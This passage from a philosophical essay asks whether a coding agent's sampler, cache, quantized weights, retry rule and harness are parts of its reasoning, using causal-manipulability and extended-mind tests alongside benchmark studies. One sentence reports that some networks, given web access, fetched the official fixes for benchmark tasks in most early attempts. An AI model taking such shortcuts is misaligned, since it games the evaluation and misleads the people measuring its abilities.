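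Both answers are partly right because they describe the agent at different levels. At the level of tokens, the reasoning repeats a cycle of prediction, draw and feedback. One server uses a single random number for the draw, while another uses the draft model and the acceptance rule together. The draft model is part of what carries out the draw on the second server, but it doesn't add a step to the reasoning. Similarly, a clock's hammer may be a single piece of brass or a brass head on a wooden handle. The handle is part of that hammer, but we can explain how clocks strike the hour without mentioning it.

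A replaceable part can still belong to the mechanism. The clock needs a hammer, whether brass or steel. Similarly, an agent can do without a draft model but not without something that selects tokens, so the argument for setting aside the draft model doesn't settle whether the sampler belongs to the mechanism.

The argument also depends on the exact acceptance rule, which servers do not always use. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a widely used shortcut in which the code draws the replacement from p itself instead of from r. In the example, the probabilities become 0.51, 0.36 and 0.13. The agent runs the tests more often than it would under the large network's distribution, because the draft model favours that tool.

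*Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (2024) describes a deliberately lossy rule that accepts a token with probability min(1, p(x) / ((1 − α) q(x))), where α sets how lenient the check is. At α = 0.4, the code accepts every proposal in the example, so the agent's distribution becomes the draft model's, and run_tests overtakes read_file as the most likely tool. Engineers would call all three versions speculative decoding, but we can explain why the agent chose one tool more often than another without mentioning the draft model only under the exact rule.

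### Storing results instead of recomputing them

Key-value caching is a simpler case. Keys and values are the vectors that later tokens draw on through attention. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the text grows, and the server can store them instead of processing the whole text again for each new token. Writing out the cups puzzle takes 5,000 tokens. Leaving the prompt aside, a server with a cache processes each of them once, while a server without one processes 1 + 2 + … + 5,000 tokens, or about 12.5 million.

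In exact arithmetic, both servers get the same keys, values and probabilities. Their intermediate results also match, which the exact form of speculative decoding does not guarantee. The cache is one of the clearest cases of code that affects only the implementation.

If Ark's server loses its cache, the agent only loses some time. Engineers also use the word "memory" for things such as the summary of earlier steps in Ark's context builder, and losing that summary changes the network's predictions.

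### Rounding and other people's requests

Real computers keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

Differences of this kind, though usually far smaller, affect the next-token distribution. A sampler that always takes the most probable token should give the same text every time, but it often doesn't. One explanation, from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), is that parallel threads on a chip finish in an unpredictable order and add numbers in that order. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* quoted this explanation and rejected it, because a forward pass normally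 contains no such race between threads.

The Lab traced the variation to batching. Servers process several users' requests together, and kernels, the programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, divide up the additions differently for different batch sizes. An agent's probabilities therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. Yuan and colleagues' measurements also fit this account, since they varied batch size among other things.

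Thinking Machines Lab prompted a large open network from the Qwen family with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With kernels that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of these kernels took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

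Later work found sources of variation other than batch size. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, showed that outputs also change with the number of chips a network is split across, and wrote kernels that remove the difference. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, set a stricter standard, under which the same prompt and starting sampler state must always give bit-for-bit identical raw scores, however the server schedules the work. They tested vLLM's batch-invariant mode and a similar mode in SGLang, another serving engine. vLLM's mode passed every comparison with Llama3.1-8B, but both engines' modes failed some comparisons in every category with Gemma3-4B, a small Google network. Qin and colleagues' own engine passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven networks.

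In their argument about continuity, Beckmann and Butlin assume that a server can rebuild a network's internal state from a transcript. One test by Qin and colleagues bears on this assumption. They compared the scores from generating text token by token with the scores from processing the finished text in larger pieces. In vLLM's default mode, only 53 of 384 pairs matched exactly on Llama3.1-8B. "Almost exactly" is therefore the right description, since exact recovery is uncommon on ordinary servers.

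Even the cache can change the output. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared generation with and without a cache on three small networks. In one experiment, about 1% of tokens differed in a 16-bit number format and none did in a 32-bit format. The paper's main claim is that the two methods produced different texts in all 31,500 pairs of runs. That result is somewhat suspect, because the networks solved only about 1% to 7% of the problems and the measured divergence was around a hundred times larger than in the other experiment. Rounding more easily explains the 1% difference.

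The effect of rounding depends on the sampler. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. With the second set of probabilities, a sampler that draws at random is about three percentage points less likely to write "know", while one that always takes the most probable token writes "have" instead, which may change everything after it.

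Long chains of reasoning offer many chances for such a switch. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning network from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, always choosing the most probable token. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the standard deviation of its accuracy across these combinations was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, a common 16-bit format, and zero in a 32-bit format.

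So a stranger's request can change what an agent writes merely by arriving at the same server at the same moment. The output depends on that request, but nobody would conclude that the request is part of the agent's reasoning. The same goes for the scheduler that put the two requests in one batch. Yet people who count every engineering device as a part usually argue this way, inferring that a device belongs to the mechanism because the output would have been different without it. The scheduler introduces a disturbance unrelated to the failing test. It is a cause of the particular text, but we lose nothing by leaving it out when we explain how the agent works.

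### Storing the network's weights more coarsely

Quantization deliberately rounds a network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Weights normally take up 16 bits each. Storing them in 8, 4 or 3 bits saves memory and time but leaves only 256, 16 or 8 possible values. If a group of weights ranges from −1 to 1, a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.33 on an evenly spaced 4-bit scale and 0.43 on a 3-bit scale. No theorem guarantees that this rounding preserves the network's probabilities, so researchers have to measure its effect.

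Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested reasoning networks of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and programming. With 8 bits for both the weights and the values passed between layers, accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point. The best 4-bit weights did nearly as well, with a drop of 1.36 points for the smallest network, but 3-bit weights were risky. Accuracy fell up to four times as much on hard competition problems as on school arithmetic.

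However, quantizing to four bits can still reduce performance. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a significant drop for a 4-bit version of the reasoning network L1 on law-school admission questions, AIME and graduate-level science. The quantization method also matters. In *CodeQuant2* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Thinking with 4-bit weights and 8-bit intermediate values averaged 0.779 with one method and 0.808 with another.

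*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed results. The results below are for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek network on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. AWQ, GPTQ and FlatQuant are quantization methods.

| Version | Accuracy | Average length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 85.6% | 5,200 tokens |
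| 3-bit weights, GPTQ | 71.6% | 6,800 tokens |
| 4 bits for weights, intermediate values and cache, FlatQuant | 66.4% | 8,000 tokens |
| 3-bit weights, AWQ | 47.0% | 23,400 tokens |

The kinds of errors also changed. The original network failed on 72 problems, and in 19 of them it reached the right solution but then abandoned it. The 3-bit AWQ version failed on 265 and abandoned a right solution in 139. Lotfi and colleagues gave both versions the same text and compared their next-token distributions at each position. The distributions differed most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of thought, and least at mathematical symbols. Larger networks were less affected, and one with 14 billion parameters lost only four points on average with the same 3-bit method.

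### When a difference makes a different agent

A quantized network goes through the same layers in the same order as the original, so its procedure looks much the same, but it computes a somewhat different function, whereas exact speculative decoding keeps the function and changes the procedure. By Pylyshyn's definitions, the quantized network is neither weakly nor strongly equivalent to the original, because strong equivalence includes weak equivalence. Applied strictly, though, these tests would also separate an agent on a busy server from the same agent on a quiet one, because server load can slightly change the network's outputs.

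Equal average scores are too loose a standard for deciding that a code change leaves the computation the same, because agents with the same score can differ in their probabilities, lines of reasoning and mistakes. In Yuan and colleagues' runs on MATH-500, which always took the most probable token, the texts diverged between server configurations on over 90% of the problems, while accuracy had a standard deviation of only about one point. Two agents that each solve 80% of 500 problems might even fail on completely different ones, so that exactly one of them succeeds on 200 of the 500.

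It is more informative to compare next-token distributions on the same contexts, as Lotfi and colleagues did. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ_x p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

which is zero when the distributions are equal and grows as they separate. With natural logarithms, the shortcut version of speculative decoding in the web-shop example has a divergence of about 0.008 from the large network, and the lenient rule has one of 0.083. Ordinary changes in server load provide a yardstick. If a modified agent diverges from the original no more than the original already varies between busy and quiet hours, there is little reason to call it a different agent. The 3-bit AWQ version of the small DeepSeek network is a plausible case of a different reasoner, since its accuracy fell by almost 39 points and its most common kind of error changed. No particular number of bits marks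 the boundary, as the 14-billion-parameter network shows.

This standard cannot define identity, because small differences add up. Version B may be close enough to A, and C close enough to B, while C is too far from A. Each version needs to be compared with the original, and how close it must be depends on the purpose of the comparison. An 8-bit version of a coding agent has the same parts in the same roles, so the question of which code does the reasoning has the same answer for both versions. Someone who has tested the original for rare, dangerous commands would still want to test the 8-bit version, because an average loss below one point could hide a change in those cases.

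Lotfi and colleagues also found a partial remedy for the abandoned solutions. Before each draw, a few lines of code subtract a fixed amount from the scores of 50 tokens such as "Wait" and "maybe". This shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23% on average, usually without loss of accuracy, and removed up to 58% of the errors in which the quantized network abandoned a correct answer. The code changes the probabilities from which the sampler draws, so we can't set it aside as an implementation detail. An engineer might still class it as an optimisation, like caching and speculative decoding, because it is short, needs no training and saves time.

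## Testing a component by changing it and observing the whole

Code that makes words such as "Wait" less likely changes the course of an agent's reasoning, so we can't set it aside as we did the cache. But that alone doesn't make it a working part, since the developer's request also changes the reasoning and a power cut ends it. Biologists have the same difficulty when they look for the parts of a living mechanism, and they deal with it by experiment.

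### Tapping a worm on the head

The roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when something touches its head. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, use this reflex to show how biologists find out whether a neuron, here the touch-sensitive neuron ALML, belongs to the mechanism. They can do three experiments:

- Disable ALML, tap the head, and see whether the worm still reverses.
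- Leave the head alone, stimulate ALML with a current, and see whether the worm reverses anyway.
- Tap the head of an intact worm and record whether ALML fires while the worm reverses.

Carl Craver turned this practice into a test in his book *Explaining the Brain* (2007). Under this test, called mutual manipulability, a part is a constituent of a process if some change to the part's activity changes the process, and some change to the process changes the part's activity. If no change to either one affects the other, the part is irrelevant, and if the effect runs in only one direction, the test is inconclusive.

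Changing a background condition typically affects the whole, but changing what the whole does leaves the condition as it was. A worm that gets cold enough stops moving, for example, but tapping its head doesn't warm or cool the dish. Strictly, this result doesn't settle whether the temperature is a component, though it is good evidence that it is a background condition. Some parts of an object fail the test in both directions. In an example from *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain*, the engine and the accelerator are components of the mechanism by which a car accelerates, but the mud flaps are not.

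Not every change counts as an intervention. Craver took the notion from James Woodward's theory of causation, in which X causes Y if we could change Y by intervening on X. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether an agent's retry rule affects how often it repairs the web shop. Woodward's four conditions, which Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, set out in full, then amount to this:

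1. The engineer's action changes the rule.
2. It overrides anything else that would set the rule, such as a user's configuration file.
3. It affects the repairs only by way of the rule.
4. It doesn't coincide with some other cause of success, such as an easier batch of tasks.

Much of what people offer as evidence about control code fails the third condition. A new release of a harness usually changes the rules, the system prompt and the tools together, so an engineer can't tell from a better score which of the changes mattered.

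### Power switches and tuning dials

Woodward uses a radio to illustrate two ways a cause can make a difference. The on/off switch affects only whether there is any sound, while the tuning dial affects which station we hear. A cause is specific to the extent that its different settings lead to different effects.

Paul Griffiths and colleagues proposed in 2015 to measure specificity in bits, as the mutual information between the settings an experimenter gives the cause and the effects that follow:

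I(C; E) = H(E) − H(E | C)

H(E) is the uncertainty about the effect, and H(E | C) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the setting of the cause. A dial with 16 equally likely stations has a specificity of log₂ 16 = 4 bits, while the switch has at most 1 bit.

In the web-shop agent, the power supply resembles the switch. Any voltage within the working range leads to the same tool. The sampler's random number resembles the dial, because it settles whether the agent reads the file, runs the tests or edits. With probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, its specificity is

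0.55 · log₂(1/0.55) + 0.30 · log₂(1/0.30) + 0.15 · log₂(1/0.15) ≈ 1.41 bits

A hundred independent choices of this kind add up to 141 bits, while the power switch still contributes one at most.

Removing a part is also not enough to test it, because the effect may not be specific to that part. The agent repairs nothing when the orchestration loop is deleted, but it also repairs nothing when the power is off. If the engineer instead lowers the limit on retries from three to one, tasks that need a third attempt fail and easy ones go on as before, which is the kind of specific change we expect from a working part.

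However, the developer's request is extremely specific, yet it is an input. The random number is also specific, although it carries no information about the failing test. So specificity helps separate background conditions from everything else, but not causes from constituents.

### Changing a whole without changing its parts

Half of Craver's test requires changing the whole process and seeing whether the part changes too. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that nobody can change the whole in the way the test demands. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when something touches them. Potassium ions leave certain cells, the pressure in the cells drops, and the tissue collapses. The folding supervenes on these events, which means it can't differ unless at least one of them does.

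Touching a leaf counts as an intervention on the folding with respect to the ions only if it affects the ions solely through the folding. But the folding doesn't cause the release of ions, because the release is part of the folding. The touch is a common cause of both, which breaks the third condition. The same argument applies to anything else that makes the plant fold, so no permitted intervention exists and the test, taken literally, would never identify a constituent of anything.

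Bert Leuridan avoids this problem by arguing that wholes and parts do cause each other. Few philosophers of mechanisms agree with him, because his view implies that a process partly causes itself.

Craver and colleagues give up the idea of intervening on the whole. A biologist who taps a worm's head, they point out, intervenes on the start of the process. The process runs from an input, the tap, to an output, the backward movement, and their revised test has four requirements:

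- If we start the process while blocking the part, the output changes or fails to appear.
- If we activate the part directly, the output appears.
- If we start the process normally and the output appears, the part becomes active along the way.
- The part's activity is of the same kind, and within an overlapping range, in all these experiments.

The first three are ordinary causal claims, so Baumgartner and Gebharter's argument doesn't apply to them. Together, the three claims show that the part lies causally between the input and the output, and Craver and colleagues hold that this is what makes a part a constituent.

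The fourth requirement, matching, excludes misleading experiments. Enough stimulation can kill the ALML neuron, but brushing the worm's head with a hair can't, so researchers learn nothing about the reflex from the neuron's death. Similarly, an engineer can turn an agent's output into gibberish by setting the temperature very high, but this is weak evidence about what the sampler does at the agent's normal settings.

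The revised test can still miss real constituents. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the axle of the pedals, and pedalling gets the rider nowhere without it, but the bracket has no activity that anyone could trigger to drive the bicycle. The test can also miss a kidney. Someone who loses one usually keeps normal blood chemistry because the other takes over, so removing a single kidney seems to make no difference.

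Baumgartner and Casini reject this repair in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. Their alternative, from *An Abductive Theory of Constitution*, treats the original obstacle as evidence. If no experiment can change the whole without changing its parts, the best explanation is that the parts make up the whole. This argument works easily for the tokens in an agent's chain of reasoning, because nobody can change the written chain without changing the tokens. It works less well for the sampler, since a server can restore the same tokens from a transcript without sampling any.

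The dispute makes little difference to what an engineer should do with an agent, because blocking a component, triggering it and recording it are sensible on either account. It is less certain what the results prove. On Baumgartner and Casini's account, they support an inference to the best explanation rather than directly showing that the component is part of the system.

### Using the test to find where thinking stops

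In 2012, David Kaplan proposed mutual manipulability as a way to settle whether thinking can extend beyond the brain. The test is neutral because it doesn't assume in advance that a mechanism stops at the skin. One of his examples is tuna, which some biologists think swim faster by using swirls that form in the water around them. To find out whether the swirls are part of the swimming mechanism, we would disturb them and watch the fish, then make the fish swim differently and watch the swirls.

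Baumgartner and Wilutzky reply in *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?* that the original test is incompatible with both sides of the debate. If nothing can pass the test, both neurons and notebooks fail it.

Beate Krickel raised the opposite worry in 2020, that the test counts too many things as parts of cognition. The mechanism behind intelligent behaviour often includes the objects that the behaviour deals with, such as the file containing the catalogue code in the web shop. Changing the file changes how the agent reasons about it, and starting the repair changes the file. The file passes the test in both directions, but hardly anyone would call it part of the agent's reasoning. Krickel therefore also requires a cognitive constituent to contribute to other kinds of behaviour. The sampler and the loop work on every task, but the catalogue file plays no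 role when the agent works on a different project.

Her condition doesn't exclude the cable between the developer's computer and the data centre. Cutting the cable stops the work, altering its signals alters the output, and changing the task changes the signals. The cable also serves every task, and its signals are as specific as a cause can be. But replacing it with another carrier that delivered the same tokens would leave every probability unchanged, as exact speculative decoding does. The test doesn't filter out such differences in implementation, so we have to set them aside before we run it.

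### The retry rule in both directions

Suppose the web-shop agent's loop has a rule that if the tests still fail after an edit, the loop adds the report to the context and calls the network again, at most three times. The rule acts between rounds, so the relevant process is the whole task, from the request to the end of the last round.

The engineer blocks the rule by setting the limit to zero and changing nothing else. If the agent's first patch makes the second page start one product too early, the run now ends with the test still failing. She triggers the rule by making the loop report a failure, in the same format as a real report, after the tests have passed. The network then searches for a bug that no longer exists. She needs many runs of each version because the draws differ every time.

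For the other direction, she changes the task. A misspelt heading takes one edit, and the rule never fires. The catalogue bug takes two attempts, and it fires once. Other parts of the agent respond differently to the same experiments:

| Part | Does changing it alter the work? | Does it behave differently on a new task? |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | It can only stop the work | Hardly |
| Line that prints the current action | No | Yes, it prints other actions |
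| Retry rule | Yes, on tasks that need another attempt | Yes, it fires more or less often |
| Sampler | Yes, it returns other tokens | Yes, the distributions and draws differ |
| Limit of 50 rounds, if no run comes near it | Only if someone lowers it a great deal | No |
| Key-value cache | Yes, if someone corrupts its contents | Yes, it stores other numbers |

The cache passes the test because it is a working part of what carries out a forward pass on that server, though we can still leave it out of a description at the level of tokens. The unused limit is like the bottom bracket because it is meant to stay the same. The retry rule's firing changes with the task but its code does not, so someone who looks for changes in the code will wrongly conclude that the rule fails the test.

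Liu and Han (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. When a response is cut off at the output limit, Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, prompts the network to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. With the network Qwen3.8-27B on 447 repair tasks, 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended at its limit of 32,000 output tokens, and 33 of those failed. Claude Code's attempts hit its own limit 66 times, and it prompted the network to continue after 64 of those cuts.

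This suggests that the request to continue was decisive, so Liu and Han added it to OpenCode for any attempt that was cut off or left the project's files unchanged. They then reran 41 tasks on which OpenCode's first attempt had failed in one of those two ways, twice with the request and twice without it. The average pass rate was 63.4% with the request and 58.5% without it. Six tasks improved, two got worse and 33 stayed the same, which could easily be chance (p = 0.29).

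But the new rule fired in only 15% of the attempts, since a response that runs too long in one attempt often doesn't in the next. The average also includes the other 85%, where the rule had nothing to change, so it is poor evidence of what the rule does when it fires. An experimenter who recorded only the scores would not have noticed this.

### Three harnesses under the same network

In their main experiment, Liu and Han replaced the entire harness. They ran seven networks under Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. All seven attempted the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted the other 447. The agents had no web access, because in early runs the DeepSeek and Qwen networks fetched the official fix from the internet in 312 of 439 attempts.

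Unlike most earlier comparisons, this one also included repeats with nothing changed. Liu and Han then compared pairs of runs on the 45 hard tasks. For five of the networks, the last column shows the number of files both runs edited as a share of the files either run edited.

| What changed between the two runs | Pairs of runs | Tasks with a different outcome (median) | Overlap of edited files |
|---|---|---|---|
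| Nothing | 22 | 13% | 0.80 |
| Harness | 21 | 13% | 0.79 |
| Network | 70 | 26% | 0.74 |

The first row is itself an experiment on control code. The network, harness and tasks were the same, so the differences came mostly from new random draws, and perhaps partly from rounding on busy servers. New draws alone changed the outcome of about six in 45 hard tasks. Changing the harness also produces new draws, and it had no visible effect beyond that of the new draws.

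The average scores were also close. Over four networks on the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 percentage points (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2), even though Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every request and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. The exceptions involved OpenCode, which trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks.

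Forty-five tasks are too few to rule out moderate effects for a single network. If two runs disagree on six tasks and the same harness does better on all six, the probability of a split that lopsided by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. With five such tasks it is about 6%, above the usual 5% threshold. Liu and Han calculate that a true difference of 13 points would go undetected about half the time.

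Other comparisons mostly agree. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), harnesses running the same network differed by 0 to 8 points, although one harness, OpenCode, used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, Goose. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes HarnessTax, a Berkeley study that ran seven networks under three harnesses on 60 tasks, three times each, and found differences of only a few points. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested harnesses on chains of successive requests on the same project, where mistakes can accumulate. None of three richer harnesses completed more chains than mini-SWE-agent with any of four networks, though the interval for the difference included zero in seven of the 12 comparisons.

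This does not show that the loop is outside the system that implements the agent's reasoning. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness as three procedures, which select the network's input, update the agent's state after each response, and determine when to stop. Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent all fit this definition and run the same basic loop. Exchanging one for another is like replacing the clock's brass hammer with a steel one. Nobody has tested the agent with the loop removed.

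The null result does count against the features that differ between the harnesses. Long instructions and specialised editing tools can't have contributed much to success with most of these networks, or the minimal harness would have fallen behind. But a tool can contribute to a repair even if the agent could manage without it, just as both kidneys work in a person who could live with one. With Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, three normal runs solved 36, 35 and 35 of the hard tasks. After Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools, two runs solved 36 and 37, since the network could still edit files through the command line. With the command line removed and the editing tools restored, it solved 34.

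### Where the large gaps come from

Some studies report far bigger effects. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested seven harnesses with three networks and found that success rates varied substantially between harnesses using the same network. *Doc2Harness* (2026) reports that the choice of harness shifted its scores by 27.4 points, almost as much as the choice of network (29.4 points). *Harness-Bench* (2026), which measured graded scores on realistic workflows, is often cited for a spread of 23.8 points between six harnesses on 106 tasks, though the benchmark has since grown to 300 tasks and seven harnesses.

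Korolev (2026), in *Fryday #8*, reports a study of ten harnesses on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks. Depending on the harness, the network GLM-5.2 solved between 23.2% and 52.4% of the tasks, and Gemma 4 26B-A4B solved between 15.2% and 36.0%. The rankings of the harnesses for the two networks were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Korolev's account is second-hand, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain, but the lack of correlation fits Liu and Han's finding that a harness can help one network and hinder another.

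Chance can explain only a small part of such gaps. In a study that Liu and Han cite, the scores from ten runs of an unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by at most 6 points. A spread that large casts doubt on a claimed gain of two or three points, but not on a gain of 27.

The adapter, the code that connects a harness to the benchmark's working environment and submits its patches, better explains some of the gap in *Claw-SWE-Bench*. OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with the full one, using the same network. An agent can solve every problem and still score low if its patches aren't submitted. The adapter made a difference of 54 points, more than any choice of network, but that doesn't show that it took part in the reasoning, since a power cut would have an even larger effect.

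How much a harness matters also depends on the network. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised version of the benchmark, compared mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and a small harness named Pi. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. In *Built on Broken Assumptions*, the small network GLM-5.3-Flash did worse under all three richer harnesses, by as much as 29 points. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) found that, among 13 networks, stronger ones tended to lose less when they moved from their usual harness to a plain one, but the trend was borderline (p = 0.051). However, *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that even a strong network, Claude Opus 5, had scores ranging from 0.30 under Pi to 0.57 under OpenHands on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks.

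In these comparisons, instructions, tools, context handling and stop rules all changed at once, which breaks Woodward's third condition. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarises an experiment by Lewis that comes much closer to a proper intervention. Lewis changed only how the harness managed the context, in a setting where the network could see little text at a time. The number of solved tasks rose from 43 to 72 out of 169, and the change also helped three other networks.

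Context management also accounts for the difference between two ARC-AGI-3 scores that the ARC Prize Foundation published for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments that humans can solve completely. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the Foundation's Standard harness, which treats all providers' networks alike, and 99.9% under its Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The Foundation considers the lower score the one to compare with those of other networks.

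Liu and Han's three harnesses also manage context differently, but without a comparable effect, probably because their tasks seldom exhausted the context. mini-SWE-agent stops when the text outgrows the network's window, and with Qwen3.8-27B this ended 11 of 45 attempts at hard tasks. The other harnesses solved only three of those 11 tasks, so the overflow did little to lower its score. Context management can make a large difference only when success depends on material that would otherwise fall outside the window.

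Neither Lewis's result nor the ARC-AGI-3 gap shows whether the context code is part of the system that implements the agent's reasoning. The scores would be the same whether the code were a working part, as memory is in a person, or only gave the network better input, as spectacles do for a reader. To learn more, an experimenter would vary what the code keeps, check whether particular later moves change accordingly, and record whether the code keeps different things in different environments.

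If the context code passed the test, it would lie between the start and end of the completed task, and Craver and colleagues would count it as a constituent of that process. But a single chain of reasoning begins after the context code has finished, so the code is only a cause of that chain, like a person who winds a clock. The sampler acts after every prediction within the chain, so it can't be excluded for the same reason.

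## Testing by functional parity and closeness of coupling

The sampler acts in the middle of every chain of reasoning, but that doesn't establish whether picking a token counts as reasoning. Philosophers have long argued over a similar question, whether notebooks, computers and other things outside the head can be part of a person's thinking. Their tests include comparing what an object does with what a brain does and examining how closely the object is tied to its user.

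### Tetris and Otto's notebook

In the video game Tetris, players rotate falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, compare three ways of finding out whether a shape fits. A player can rotate it in her imagination, press a button that rotates it on the screen, or, in an imagined future, use a brain implant that performs the same rotation as the computer. They cite Kirsh and Maglio, who measured about 1,000 milliseconds for mental rotation and about 300 for the button, including the time to select it. Players often press the button to learn whether the shape fits, not just to move it into place.

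Clark and Chalmers think the implant's work is clearly as cognitive as mental rotation. The button starts the same computation outside the head. From this they conclude that a process outside the head is part of a cognitive process if we would not hesitate to call it cognitive were it inside. Philosophers call this the parity principle.

Their other example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. If the notebook gave 51st Street, he would walk there, even if nothing in his head were different. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as other people believe things they aren't thinking about. Four features of the case support this:

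1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. He can get the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

In "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers question whether a belief must have been consciously endorsed in the past, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing. Their criterion that a resource be a constant in the person's life doesn't require a permanent connection. A memory module that someone plugged into her brain only when needed would still be part of her thinking while plugged in.

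### The four conditions applied to control code

If we put the network in Otto's place and the control code in the notebook's, the web-shop agent gives mixed results.

| Condition | Sampler | Retry rule | Orchestration loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Met: no token comes out without it | Met: it applies whenever the tests fail | Met: every round runs through it |
| Easy access | Met: the chosen token is in the next input | Fails, unless the code shows the network how many attempts remain | Fails: the network can't inspect the stop rule |
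| Automatic acceptance | Partly met: the next pass builds on the token, but later text may reject it | Partly met: the network usually tries again, but may object that the test is wrong | Makes no sense: the loop offers no claim to accept |
| Past acceptance | Makes no sense: each draw is new | Fails: a developer wrote the rule | Fails: a developer wrote the loop |

The sampler comes closest, with two of the three features that Clark and Chalmers consider crucial and part of the third. Even counting part of the third is a little generous, because Otto could doubt a notebook entry before acting on it. The network can't withhold a token from its own next input and can only write something like "Wait, that's wrong" afterwards.

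The four conditions describe a store of information, so they fit some parts of an agent well and others badly. Suppose an agent writes project notes to a file, and its code loads the file at the start of every task. The file meets all four conditions about as well as Otto's notebook does, if we ignore the word "consciously". The sampler and the loop are processes, so the Tetris button is a better comparison for them, and the parity principle applies to them more directly than the four conditions do.

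### Moving the code without changing what it does

Suppose an engineer compiles the sampler into the network's last layer. The new layer takes each token's score z_i, draws a separate random number u_i between 0 and 1, computes

z_i − log(−log u_i)

and returns the token with the highest result. This procedure, known as the Gumbel-max trick, selects each token with exactly its softmax probability.

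Suppose an engineer builds the sampler into the network, so that a forward pass ends in a token instead of a distribution. Anyone who draws the boundary of the reasoning around the network has to count the sampler after the change but not before it, although every possible course of reasoning is exactly as likely as it was. That boundary depends on how engineers package their software. A boundary drawn around the chip that runs the network has a similar problem, because an engineer could move the orchestration loop onto that chip without changing the reasoning. Servers already split large networks across several chips, and nobody thinks this excludes the layers on the second chip from the reasoning.

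Applied correctly, the parity test gives the same verdict before and after a move that changes only location, but the move doesn't show which verdict is right. If the engineer also retrains the network with its new last layer, the other parameters may adapt to that layer, and a different verdict could then be based on more than location.

To test the sampler for parity, we can imagine a person with a chip in her head that draws a random number whenever she is torn between two options. Some people would call the draw part of her thinking, while others would call it a disturbance. The parity principle covers only processes that we would accept as part of thinking without hesitation, so it doesn't settle whether the sampler is part of the agent's reasoning.

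The parity test works somewhat better for the retry rule. When a person checks a sum, finds it wrong and starts again, we readily count the decision to start again as part of her reasoning. The part of the rule that calls the network again after a failed test does a similar job. The limit of three attempts is more like the time limit on an exam. However, the person usually has some idea of what went wrong, while the rule uses only the fact that pytest reported a failure. Whether the two do the same job depends on how detailed the comparison is.

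### How much similarity parity requires

*Extended cognition and the mark of the cognitive* (Rowlands, 2009) argues that critics misread the parity principle when they take it to require outer processes to resemble inner ones. But the principle still needs some standard for what would count as cognitive inside the head. *Extended cognition and the priority of cognitive systems* (Rupert, 2010) concludes that parity by itself doesn't separate the cognitive from everything else. *Cognitive extension* (Walter, 2010) argues that the parity argument can't start without a standard, but that if we had one, we could apply it directly and wouldn't need parity.

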